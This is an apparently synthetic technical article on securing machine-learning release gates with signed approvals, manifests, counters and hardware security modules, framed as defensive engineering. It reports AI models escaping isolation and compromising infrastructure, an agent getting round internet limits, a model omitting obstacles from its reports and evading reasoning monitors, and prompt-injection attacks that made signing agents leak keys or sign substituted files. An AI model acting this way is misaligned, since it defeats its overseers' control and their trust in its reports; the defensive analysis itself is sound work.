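# Signed approvals for machine-learning model releases: preventing forgery, replay and bypass

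## What a release gate does and how its approvals can fail

A release gate is a check that a machine-learning model must pass before it runs in production, on the servers that answer real users. To pass, the model must carry a valid approval token, which is a signed message that permits one named model to run under stated conditions. If the token is missing, altered or out of date, the servers do not load the model.

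Companies need release gates because of how they assemble and ship models. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, point out that automated pipelines fetch weights (the numbers a model learned in training), datasets and software packages from third parties. Teams rarely use cryptography to bind claims about these parts, such as scan results or the origin of the training data, to the files themselves. The paper proposes a "promotion gate" that examines the evidence for each artifact, then allows, quarantines or blocks it, and records every decision. It is a position paper with a design and a test plan but no measurements yet.

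A valid signature shows who approved which bytes, but not that the model is safe. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes this limit for the Python library of the same name, which checks saved models before a program loads them. The library compares a model file with a record made when the file was saved, so a model that was already malicious by then passes every later check. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone also cannot rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a rare trigger sets off, because the file with the backdoor may be the genuine file. Evaluators and approvers have to judge whether a model is safe, and the gate only enforces their decision.

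### A release withheld

A release gate has to enforce decisions like the one OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, although it had improved on others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released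 a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

A company in that position might hold three large sets of weights with nearly identical names but allow its public servers to load only two. A gate would have to admit GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 and refuse GPT-6.1, even if somebody renames the files or mislabels a deployment job. Permission can also depend on where the model runs. Jain told Reuters that the bar is "extremely high" when models ship to users, and OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a separate blocking evaluation before internal use. An approval for internal research should therefore not allow a model to run on the public servers. The gate described below is hypothetical, and none of this implies that OpenAI enforces its decisions with signed tokens.

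A signature on GPT-6.2 Astra would not have certified that the model was free of faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. According to the card, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI knew this and released the model. A gate would have enforced that decision just as it would have enforced the refusal seven weeks earlier.

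### One release, from evaluation to loading

Suppose a company has trained a model with 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Five people are authorized to approve releases, and any three of them must agree, a rule known as a quorum of 3 of 5. The model will run on 40 servers. The last approval the gate accepted was number 117, so this release will carry number 118.

A team first runs its tests on the weights and writes up the results. An attacker who controls the test machines could falsify the results, or leave them intact and later submit different weights for release. To make such a swap detectable, the team records a digest of what it tested. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one page or 140 GB. The team uses a hash function *H* to compute *d* =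 *H*(*A*) for the tested file *A*, and anyone who later receives a file *A′* computes *H*(*A′*) and compares it with *d*. Any change to the file gives a different digest for all practical purposes, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches. Since a large model fills many files, the approval usually contains the digest of a manifest, which lists the digests of all the files.

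The approvers then read the results and decide. The release can still go ahead if two of them are away, but two dishonest approvers cannot push it through by themselves. An attacker at this step targets the approvers or the screens that show them what they are approving.

Signing lets a machine check the decision. Each approver, or a signing service that acts once three have agreed, digitally signs a message containing the digest, the environment and the approval number. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which no one else holds. The matching public key can only verify signatures, so the company can safely copy it to every server. The servers must still protect the public key from replacement, because an attacker who substitutes his own can sign approvals that the servers will accept.

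Some systems instead use a shared-key authentication code, most often HMAC. The sender uses a secret key *K* to compute a tag *t* = HMAC<sub>*K*</sub>(*M*) over the message *M*, and the receiver repeats the computation with the same key and compares the tags. This is simple and works when sender and receiver trust each other fully, but it suits a release gate badly. If each of the 40 servers checks approvals for itself, each needs *K*, and a thief who breaks into any one of them can forge approvals for all. The tag also cannot prove who approved a release, since every holder of *K* could have made it.

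Next, the deployment pipeline, the software that moves models towards production, delivers the weights and the token. The gate verifies the signature, recomputes the digest, and compares the token's environment and approval number with its own. Whoever runs the pipeline controls the delivery and perhaps the gate's settings. The check also takes time. Dhekne measured about 307 MiB per second for SHA-256 verification of a 1 GiB file on one Linux system, with the file already cached. At that rate, 140 GB would take a little over seven minutes. Faster hardware and parallel hashing would shorten this, but a delay of minutes during an outage tempts people to switch the check off.

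A server should load a model only after its checks pass. Some common Python formats, including pickle, can execute code while a program rebuilds the model from its file, so a check that runs after loading is too late to prevent this. Modelstamp authenticates its record first, then checks the file's size and digest, then checks the installed software versions, and loads the model last. An attacker who controls the server could still swap the file between the check and the load, or replace the checking program itself.

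### Fresh values and trusted hardware

An approval's signature still verifies long after the approvers sign it, so the gate needs another way to tell a current approval from an old one. It can send out a nonce, a fresh random value that the reply must contain, which shows that the reply was made after the request. Alternatively, it can keep a counter, a stored number that only increases. If the counter is at 117, the gate rejects approval 112 because its number is lower, without having to contact the signers. But if someone restores the gate's disk from last month's backup, the counter drops and the gate accepts old approvals again, so the counter may need its own hardware.

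Release gates often use three kinds of hardware. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses keys without revealing them. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to it may be able to request signatures for a while, but cannot extract the key. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware component inside an ordinary server. It records measurements (digests) of the software that the machine starts, keeps counters and signs reports. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area protected by the processor, whose memory is isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A gate that runs inside a TEE has some protection even from the server's administrator.

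The word "attestation" often causes confusion because two fields use it differently. In software supply-chain work, it means a signed statement about an artifact, such as that a model passed a test or came from a particular training run. Tan and colleagues use it this way when they propose to issue training claims in the format of in-toto, a supply-chain standard, and sign them through the signing service Sigstore. In hardware security, it means signed evidence from a TPM or TEE about the software on a machine. Plainer names are *signed claim* for a statement about the model and *host attestation* for evidence about the server. Neither can replace the other, because a compromised server can run a model with valid signed claims and an uncompromised server can run an untested model.

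### Forgery, replay and bypass

Forgery is creating an approval that nobody gave. If an intruder obtains the signing key and signs an approval for a model that the approvers never saw, the forged approval passes every check at the gate.

Replay is the reuse of a genuine approval at a time or in an environment it was not meant for. Suppose approval 112 released a model that the company later withdrew because of a fault, and someone presents the old token again with the old weights. The signature is real and the digest matches, so the gate can reject the token only by checking the counter. Using a test-environment token in production is also replay.

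Bypass means putting a model into production without the gate's check. For example, an engineer might copy the weights straight to one of the 40 servers and start the serving program by hand. This works even if the cryptography is sound, because the approval's signature is never checked.

Dhekne tested the limits of Modelstamp with eight constructed cases. The library rejected an altered model file, an edited digest, an unsigned substitute for a signed pair of model and record, and a substitute signed with an unknown key. It accepted the other four: a complete replacement of an unsigned pair, a change to descriptive details in an unsigned record, a replacement by someone who held the shared key, and an older signed pair presented again. Dhekne had predicted all eight results, and they are not a detection rate. They do show that forgery by a key holder and replay can succeed even when the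 software works as designed. The cases do not include bypass because Dhekne assumes that the verifying program and its process are sound. Tan and colleagues likewise assume an environment that can enforce the gate's policy, though providing one is a large part of the work of building a gate.

| Defence | Forgery | Replay | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected signing key | Keeps thieves from copying the key | No help | No help |
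| Token bound to the gate's current state, with a counter | No help | Rejects old or misplaced tokens | No help |
| Host attestation | No help | No help | Reveals a server with altered gate software |
| Control of all paths to production | No help | No help | Removes routes that avoid the gate |

The failures also look different in the gate's log. A forgery leaves an accepted token that the approvers have no record of. A replay shows the same approval number twice, unless someone has also reset the log. A bypass leaves no entry, so the company can detect it only by comparing the models running on its servers with those the gate admitted.

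### The attackers

An outsider who steals credentials gains the victim's access. An ordinary engineer's login may let the outsider upload weights, start deployments and read old tokens, which is enough to attempt a replay. The outsider can forge an approval only if the login also gives access to the signing service.

The pipeline administrator is more dangerous and doesn't need to steal anything. They can change the gate's settings, restore its database to an earlier state, or add a second deployment route, supposedly for emergencies. A design that is secure only if the administrator is honest effectively has one approver, however many the quorum rule requires.

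A dishonest approver can provide one of the three valid signatures that a release needs. The quorum stops this person from acting alone, but the other two signatures may not be hard to get from busy colleagues who approve what they are shown.

Someone with physical access to a server, such as a data-centre technician, can remove disks, attach equipment and tamper with the machine below the level that software can observe. An attacker who wants to run an unapproved model needs to compromise only one of the 40 servers.

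The last attacker is an automated agent, an AI system that holds pipeline permissions for deployment work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, circumvented their isolation controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, though only in simulation. The same article describes an agent that got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended roughly two and a half hours later. An unapproved model could answer many users in that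 time, which is a reason to block it at loading rather than rely on detecting it afterwards.

Such an agent need not be hostile. GPT-6.1 Astra was kept from release partly because it tended to carry on without permission. An agent with the same tendency, given the task of getting a model into production, might well work around a missing approval. It should therefore have no access to an approver's key and no permission to change the gate.

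## Specifying exactly what an approval covers

An approval token identifies a model by a digest, so the approval covers only the bytes that went into that digest. The company in the example has 140 GB of weights, plus many smaller files and programs that turn the weights into a service. If the approvers sign a digest of the weights alone, an engineer can rewrite the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the gate will admit the result as approved.

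### Building the manifest

The token identifies the whole manifest by a single root digest. The procedure below follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS.

The release team lists every file by its path, then hashes each one. CoSAI considers one hash over all the files sufficient for a small model. Larger models need a hash for each file, so that several processors can share the work, and the largest files need a hash for each portion. Separate hashes also let operators see which file failed a check.

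The team then writes the list in a canonical form, meaning that any given list has only one permitted sequence of bytes. Otherwise two programs could write the same list in a different order or with different spacing, and its hash would change although no file had. Dhekne's Modelstamp handles this for its own records by sorting the field names and leaving out optional spaces. For files *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>n</sub> at paths *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the steps are:

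*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*F*<sub>i</sub>)

*M* = canon((*p*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*p*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n</sub>))

*r* = *H*(*M*)

Here *M* is the manifest and *r* is the root digest. The team signs the manifest, and the approval token contains *r*. The list includes paths because a file's location can determine what it does. For example, if a release contains a strict safety filter for the public and a lax one for internal tests, swapping their names leaves the set of digests unchanged but changes the pairs of paths and digests, and therefore the root.

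CoSAI treats a release's signature as valid only if every file on disk matches the manifest, though it lets a user who needs one of several file formats check only the files in use. A release gate can allow this exception only if the serving program cannot open the unchecked files. The gate should also reject any file that the manifest does not list, because checking only the listed files would not detect added ones.

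A file that someone forgot to list in the manifest is harder to catch because the gate logs no error. The team can look for omissions by running the service in a test environment, recording every file it opens and comparing that record with the manifest.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a tool and file format for signing models. CoSAI recommends the format and reports that NVIDIA has shipped an OMS signature with every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The signature is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format. That file has three layers.

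The innermost layer is an in-toto statement containing the manifest, which pairs each file with its digest and has room for further fields, such as a model card (a description of the model and its test results). Anyone can write such a statement, so it proves nothing by itself.

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) wraps the statement and a signature over it. A gate with the right public key can now detect any change to the manifest.

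The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds either a public key or a chain of certificates that ties a key to a name, so a verifier can tell who signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the Sigstore service issues these certificates. A training job gets a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The service then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, where the company can spot a model that an insider has signed in its name. Proof of the log entry is distributed with the model, so others can verify the signature after the certificate expires.

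Companies can also use OMS without the Sigstore service. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that OMS accepts self-signed certificates and ordinary key pairs, with the same hashing scheme and bundle. They recommend checking the signature when someone uploads a model, selects it for deployment or uses it to build another model. CoSAI would ideally add a check immediately before the model is loaded from disk into memory, which is when a release gate operates.

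The bundle carries its own key or certificate, so a gate that checks a signature only against the bundle could accept one made by an attacker. The gate needs its own list of permitted signers. It also must not treat a training job's signature as the approvers' permission to release the model, because that signature is only a claim about where the model came from.

### What belongs in the manifest

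The manifest should include everything that can change what users receive.

| Part of the release | What a change could do | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Substitute another model or add a hidden behaviour | Digest of each file or portion |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads | Turn the same text into different input | File digest |
| Chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into one input | Drop, move or add instructions | File digest |
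| Adapters, small sets of extra weights | Alter behaviour while the main weights stay the same | File digests and the settings that combine them |
| Serving code and its libraries | Rewrite answers or skip a filter | Digest of the container image |
| Safety filters | Let harmful requests or answers through | Digests of the rules and of any filter model |
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | Remove a restriction | File digest |
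| Quantisation settings, which control how many bits store each weight | Run different weights from those tested | File digest |

A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) use the image's digest to cover safety rules written into the serving code. They advise developers to move such rules into separate files where possible. Approvers can then see that a release changes one filter rule, whereas any edit to the code changes the whole image's digest.

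A list of model files does not cover the documents that some services look up and add to the model's input, so their framework also has the company sign a list of permitted sources. Approving a source's address does not fix its contents unless the list also includes digests of the documents. Code that the service downloads while running can also change after approval, and the simplest remedy is to forbid such downloads in production.

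An approval needs to account for libraries because they can change while the model file stays identical. Dhekne tested Modelstamp in 14 constructed cases of this kind. Modelstamp reported a change from scikit-learn 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 and correctly ignored changes to six packages that the model did not use. By default, it warns about a changed library but still loads the model.

A container digest is stricter, since even a security patch to an unrelated package changes it and requires a new approval. This is inconvenient, but Modelstamp's selective method is a poor fit for gating large language models because the nine packages it tracks don't include PyTorch, which many of these models run on.

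### Why signing some of the files is not enough

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker can do with the files that companies tend to leave unsigned. They changed a wrapper (the program that builds the prompt and edits the answer before the user sees it) and a configuration file that the wrapper reads, but not the weights. A hidden check in the wrapper altered the answer only when the two files matched, so a reviewer who inspected only one file could easily miss it. An attacker would need to get both files into the release, for example by publishing them in a repository that developers copy from. For ethical reasons, the researchers made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer.

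They ran the attack on 15 models, 11 open and four commercial. On the five models in their main comparison, the altered text reached the final output in 91% to 100% of cases. When Sigstore signatures covered items such as the weights or containers, but not the wrapper and its configuration, the figure was 75% to 82%.

The hidden check worked every time its conditions held, so that drop is not evidence of partial protection. Arif and colleagues attribute it to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the output, and they classify partial signing as a defence that does not block the attack.

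Ordinary evaluation might not have caught it either. Accuracy on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative film reviews, fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, because the scoring program extracts the answer and ignores the text around it. The researchers also uploaded an application containing the altered files to Hugging Face and GitHub and received no automated security warning.

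They argue that signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack. They did not measure this, but the argument is sound, since an altered wrapper no longer matches its digest. Signing does not help if the malicious files are already in the release when the approvers sign, so somebody has to review the wrapper and its configuration together before they sign.

Arif and colleagues also built a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest. The filter ignores comments and some spacing differences so that harmless reformatting does not interrupt the service, but they acknowledge that too loose a rule could let a meaningful edit through. In Python, for instance, a line's indentation can determine whether it runs. A release gate should therefore hash the files byte for byte and use a canonical form only for the list.

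### Quantised and fine-tuned models

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Converting the 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 would shrink it from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and the new files would have different digests. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, also changes the weights. In both cases the gate blocks the resulting model until that model has its own approval.

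Once the weights are rounded, the evaluation report describes a model that the company no longer intends to run. Rounding may barely change the model's behaviour, or it may weaken a refusal that the approvers relied on, and they cannot know which without testing. CoSAI therefore requires a new signature for every derived model, including one made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

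The running model can differ from the one the evaluators tested even when the digest matches. Some serving programs quantise the weights while loading them, which leaves the files on disk unchanged, and an adapter can change the model's output without altering the main weights. The manifest must therefore include the quantisation settings and any adapters. For quantisation, it is simpler to quantise first, test the model in that form and approve the resulting files.

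A derived model's manifest can record the root digest of the model it came from, which CoSAI calls signature chaining. This record lets approvers find earlier test results and decide which tests to repeat, but the earlier approval does not cover the derived model.

New approvals become a burden if the company edits its system prompt every week. Keeping separate lists for the weights and the configuration, with a root digest that covers both, can reduce the work. After a change to the prompt, the approvers can see that the weights are the same and may require fewer tests. They still need to approve the combination, since the two files in Arif and colleagues' attack altered the output only when used together.

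### Binding the test results and the policy

The approvers base their decision on evidence, and that evidence must also identify the model it describes. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- An integrity claim states that a model has a particular digest.
- A provenance claim states which process and inputs produced the model, such as a training run and its datasets.
- A property claim states something about the model itself, such as its score on a test.

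Each claim also names the person or system that makes it, so the company can decide whose claims to accept.

An evaluation report supports a property claim. To bind the report to the release, the evaluators compute the root digest *r* from the files they loaded rather than copying it from the release request, which might name a different model. They write *r* into the report *E* and compute the report's digest, *e* = *H*(*E*). Then they sign a short statement that names *r* as its subject and contains the result, the version of the test suite and *e*. An in-toto statement can hold all of this.

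The company also computes a digest *q* = *H*(*Q*) of its release policy *Q*, which sets out the tests a model must pass. The approval token contains *r*, *e* and *q*. Before signing the token, the signing service checks that the evaluators' statement contains the same *r* and *e*, that an authorized evaluator signed the statement, and that *q* is the digest of the policy now in force.

Suppose version 7 of the policy adds a test for unauthorized tool use. If a token contains the digest of version 6, the gate can reject the model because the approvers applied the old rules. The version number alone would be weaker evidence, because someone could edit the document without changing the number.

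The report cannot be one of the files in the manifest because it contains the root digest *r*, which would then depend on the report's own digest, and the team could never finish either. Keeping the report separate avoids this circular dependency and lets other evaluators add reports about the same model later without changing *r*.

CoSAI recommends signing claims as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile, because if the two digests differ, the company knows that someone changed the model in between.

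A signature does not show that an evaluation result is true. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests when it refused 80%, the signature proves only who reported 99% and that nobody has altered the figure since. CoSAI's remedy is to withdraw trust from people who make false claims. That may make publishers more careful over time, but it comes too late for a release gate, because the model may have answered users for weeks before anyone finds the error.

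The company can make lying harder by having a second team repeat some of the tests and sign its own results. It can also put a digest of the raw test outputs in the report, so that auditors can recalculate the score. These measures do not help if the test misses the fault. CoSAI suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to accept because a signed false result is good evidence against the person who signed it.

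### How long the check takes

Dhekne's median verification time grew in proportion to file size, from 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB to 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. The earlier estimate of seven minutes for 140 GB assumes that time stays proportional to size far beyond the largest file tested. Verification would take longer on a slow disk or network.

Parallel hashing is the easiest improvement. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so a second processor cannot speed up a single hash, but it can hash another file or another portion of the same file. Sixteen processes at Dhekne's rate would finish in about 27 seconds if the storage could deliver roughly 5 GB per second. The signer and the gate must divide large files at the same points, or their digests will differ, so the manifest should record the portion size.

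*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. Some systems load weights directly from storage into GPU memory, so the main processor never handles the bytes it would have to hash. Sentry divides the weights in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating until one remains, which forms a Merkle tree. The version that reads the weights in place needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, while the version that first copies them into a contiguous region needs another 8.6 GB.

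The in-place version was the fastest in most settings, at 11 to 269 times the speed of conventional hashing on the CPU. The 269-fold figure is for the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with sequential hashing on a 64-core machine, so parallel hashing on those cores would probably have narrowed the gap. The model in the example is about 16 times the size of their largest and would not fit on the 48 GB GPU they used for their main tests. Sentry currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

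Checking the weights in GPU memory leaves an attacker less opportunity to swap them between the check and their use. But this check happens after a program has opened the model file, which is too late if the file is a pickle that runs code. A company that verifies on the GPU should therefore store its weights in a format that holds only data, such as Safetensors. The gate also has to hash the tokenizer, templates and serving code in the usual way.

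Spina and colleagues propose that the company store the weights under authenticated encryption instead of hashing them separately at startup. This encryption attaches a check value to the encrypted data, and decryption fails if someone without the key has changed even one byte. A server that receives encrypted weights must decrypt them anyway, so the integrity check adds little work, though the draft gives no timings.

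Spina and colleagues describe the assurance as equivalent to hashing, which is true only against an outsider without the key. Authenticated encryption normally relies on a shared secret, so, as with HMAC, a thief who takes the key from one server can encrypt substitute weights that the others will accept. The gate could catch the substitute by comparing the decrypted weights with the signed manifest, but that brings back the hashing time the proposal was meant to save. Encryption is still useful for keeping the weights secret in storage, while parallel hashing against the manifest ties them to the approval and takes perhaps half a minute.

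## Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module

Anyone who can use the private signing key can approve any model. If the company keeps the key in a file on a pipeline server, any program with enough permissions on that server can read it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a case in which an email containing instructions for the agent extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, in under five minutes. Software vaults are safer, but they still copy the key into memory when a program needs it, and an intruder with privileged access can recover it from there. A hardware security module (HSM) computes the signature itself, so the key never has to enter the server's memory.

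### From key generation to backup

The module should generate the key with its own random number generator. If the company imports a key made elsewhere, a copy may survive on the machine that made it, and no setting in the module can erase that copy.

The operator marks the key as non-exportable. Most modules support this through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface for devices that hold keys. A key with the *sensitive* attribute cannot leave the module in plain form, but it may still leave in encrypted form, and whoever holds the decryption key can then read it. To prevent this, the operator must also set the *extractable* attribute to false. The operator should allow the key to be used only for signing. Other PKCS#11 attributes record whether the module generated the key and whether the key has ever been extractable.

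A remote auditor cannot see these settings, so some devices provide key attestation, a signed statement about each key they generate. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's root certificate. *I-HITL* (2026), a proposal for hardware-backed human approval, points out that such a statement can cover only keys that the device created, and that even those may be extractable. The auditor therefore has to read the policy in the statement as well as verify its signature. TPMs offer similar evidence: *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how a manufacturer's credential identifies a key built into the chip, which lets a verifier confirm that a separate signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.

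If the module breaks, a non-exportable key is lost with it. Many manufacturers provide a backup function that encrypts the key so that only another of their modules can restore it. The company can divide control of the backup among several custodians, for example by giving each a smart card and requiring three cards to restore the key. Anyone who obtains three cards, the backup file and a compatible module can restore the key and sign approvals with it, so the cards need as much protection as the key.

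A release gate may not need a backup of the signing key. If the key is lost, tokens it has already signed still verify, whereas losing an encryption key makes data unreadable. The company can generate one key in each of two modules at the start and put both public keys on the gate's list of permitted signers. If one module fails, the company can sign with the other, and neither private key ever has to leave its module.

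### One signing request

Suppose three of the five approvers have agreed to approval 118. The signing service, the program that stands between them and the module, then does the following:

1. It receives the root digest, the digests of the evaluation report and policy, the environment and the approval number, along with the three approvals.
2. It verifies the approvals and the evaluators' signed statement, then writes the token itself in canonical form. It should never sign bytes that the requester has already assembled, since they might differ from what the approvers saw.
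3. It opens a PKCS#11 session with the module and logs in.
4. It looks up the key by its label. The module returns a handle, a number that refers to the key during this session and contains no part of it.
5. It sends the handle and the token, or a hash of the token. The module checks that the session and the key's attributes allow signing, computes the signature and returns it.
6. It verifies the signature with the public key, logs the request and result, and releases the token.

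At step 5 the module receives only bytes, which it cannot interpret. It would sign an approval for the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra just as it would for GPT-6.2, if the request came through a valid session. Much of the security therefore depends on the checks in step 2.

### Checks in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio designed such checks for an AI agent that requests signatures on documents and software. They treat the agent as untrusted because text in an email or a web page may redirect it.

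Their software first requires the agent to be on a register, with a list of tools it may use. Each conversation gets a short session with a limited number of signatures, 15 in their tests, and a fixed record of the user's original request. If the operator knows in advance what the agent should sign, they register the document's SHA-256 digest before the agent reads anything, and the software then rejects any other document. If no digest is registered, or the agent has fetched outside content, a person must approve the signature, and silence counts as refusal. A second language model also compares the proposed action with the user's request.

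The evaluation of the design ran 12 attack scenarios four times on each of three models. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials. With them, none succeeded, giving a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate.

In 72 trials, the attacker tried to get the agent to sign a substitute document. Without the checks, 22.2% of these attacks succeeded even though the key was behind the hardware interface, so protecting the key did not prevent wrong signatures. With the checks, none succeeded, because a wrong digest never matches. In another 36 trials, the attacker tried to steal the key. This worked in 22.2% of trials when the key was in an ordinary file and never with the keystore, because there was no file to read. Both zero rates follow from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

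The second language model was much less dependable. When the user asked for a signature on "contract.txt", it blocked all 60 of the attacker's attempts to substitute "appendix_b.txt", but none of 60 when the attacker renamed the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Model releases often have names this similar, so a release gate should not rely on a judgement about names.

A gate can always use the stronger check, because the approvers know the root digest before anyone asks for a signature. The signing service can therefore refuse every request without a registered digest, and it doesn't need the language model. The agent must have no access to registration, and in this design it has none. Sambrook and Sovio also warn that ordinary tools such as Git can use a PKCS#11 device directly, which skips all the checks. The release key must therefore be separate from any key that those tools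 can access.

They claim that the agent cannot extract the key, however it behaves. They ran the attacks on SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM but has no tamper resistance. They confirmed that their software also worked with a real TPM, but did not repeat the attacks there. The claim does not cover physical attacks, timing measurements or a compromised operating system. The last exclusion is serious for a release gate, because a pipeline administrator may control the operating system that runs the checks. The prototype's audit log also has no protection against later edits. Speed is no obstacle, as the fixed checks and signature took about 350 milliseconds with the TPM.

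### A development key that marks its own output

Developers need to test a signing system before the company has bought or configured its hardware security module, so they often start with a key stored in software. They then risk using the same key in production.

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens plans for editing genomes, including plans written by AI agents, and issues a signed "passport" with its decision. The released version signs with an HMAC key, which it generates at installation and keeps in the same process as the screening program. Every passport made under this default contains a marker disclosing this. The marker is inside the signed part, so removing it invalidates the signature, and a verifier can recognise a development passport without asking anyone. The verifier has to reject such passports only if the organisation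 deploying the system configures it to.

The marker protects against mistakes better than against attackers, because someone who breaks into the process can take the HMAC key and sign a passport with no marker. A production gate should therefore leave development keys off its list of permitted signers and use the marker as a second check. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) applies a similar rule to hardware evidence: a verifier must not accept a development attestation as a full hardware guarantee, and a device without a secure chip must mark its signatures accordingly.

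For real use, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues call for keeping the key outside the screening process, in an HSM or a managed secret store, and having a separate service do the signing. They also call for a documented procedure to replace and revoke keys, and for verification by a party that cannot sign. The last requirement rules out HMAC, which uses the same key to sign and verify.

### What FIPS 140-3 levels test

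Sellers of HSMs usually advertise a FIPS 140-3 level. Cooper and Schaffer (2019), in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, set out this US government standard, which has four levels of increasing strictness. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains that accredited laboratories test modules against requirements in 11 areas, and that a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the reports and issues the certificates. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

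The levels differ most visibly in physical protection and in how operators log in. The comparison below draws on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), an early draft that NIST later retired.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components only | Separate roles |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that reveal tampering | Login by role or by individual |
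| 3 | Strong enclosure that detects opening and can erase the keys | Login by individual |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole module | Login by individual with several factors |

Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for a release key. At Level 2, a technician who opens the module leaves evidence, but the key may be stolen before anyone notices. Level 3 also requires the module to identify each operator, which makes its log more useful after an incident.

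The laboratory tests the module, not the signing service that sends it requests, so a module with a Level 3 certificate can still sign whatever a compromised pipeline submits. The 2009 draft warns that using a conforming module is not enough to secure the overall system. The certificate also applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions, so it may no longer cover the module after an update.

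The overall level can hide differences between areas. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, published a security policy for the module behind its Key Management Service (KMS). The policy gives an overall Level 3 but lists non-invasive security as not applicable. That area covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker deduces a key from measurements such as power use without opening the device. According to AWS, KMS previously had an overall Level 2 even though it met Level 3 in four areas, including physical security. A buyer should check the levels for individual areas in the certificate's table as well as the overall level.

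US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection. Private companies can choose whether to use validated modules, but those that do should check which version of the standard a certificate refers to, because NIST scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to its Historical List after 21 September 2026.

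### Where to keep the key

A dedicated module gives the company the most control. It can sit in a locked room and work without an internet connection, and some modules require several operators to log in before using a key. The module can be small and ordinary. Yubico (2026), for example, announced a FIPS 140-3 certificate for its YubiHSM 2 in June. The company has to maintain the module, keep a spare and train people to use both. It can also rent a dedicated module from a cloud provider, which takes over the physical upkeep.

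A cloud key service runs shared modules for many customers. Encryption Consulting contrasts the shared AWS KMS with AWS CloudHSM, which gives each customer its own module, and reports that both have Level 3 validation. The shared service suits a small team because the provider handles hardware failures and the signing service needs only a network call. The weak point is the cloud account, because a pipeline administrator who also administers that account can grant themselves permission to sign. The company should put the key in a separate account under different administrators.

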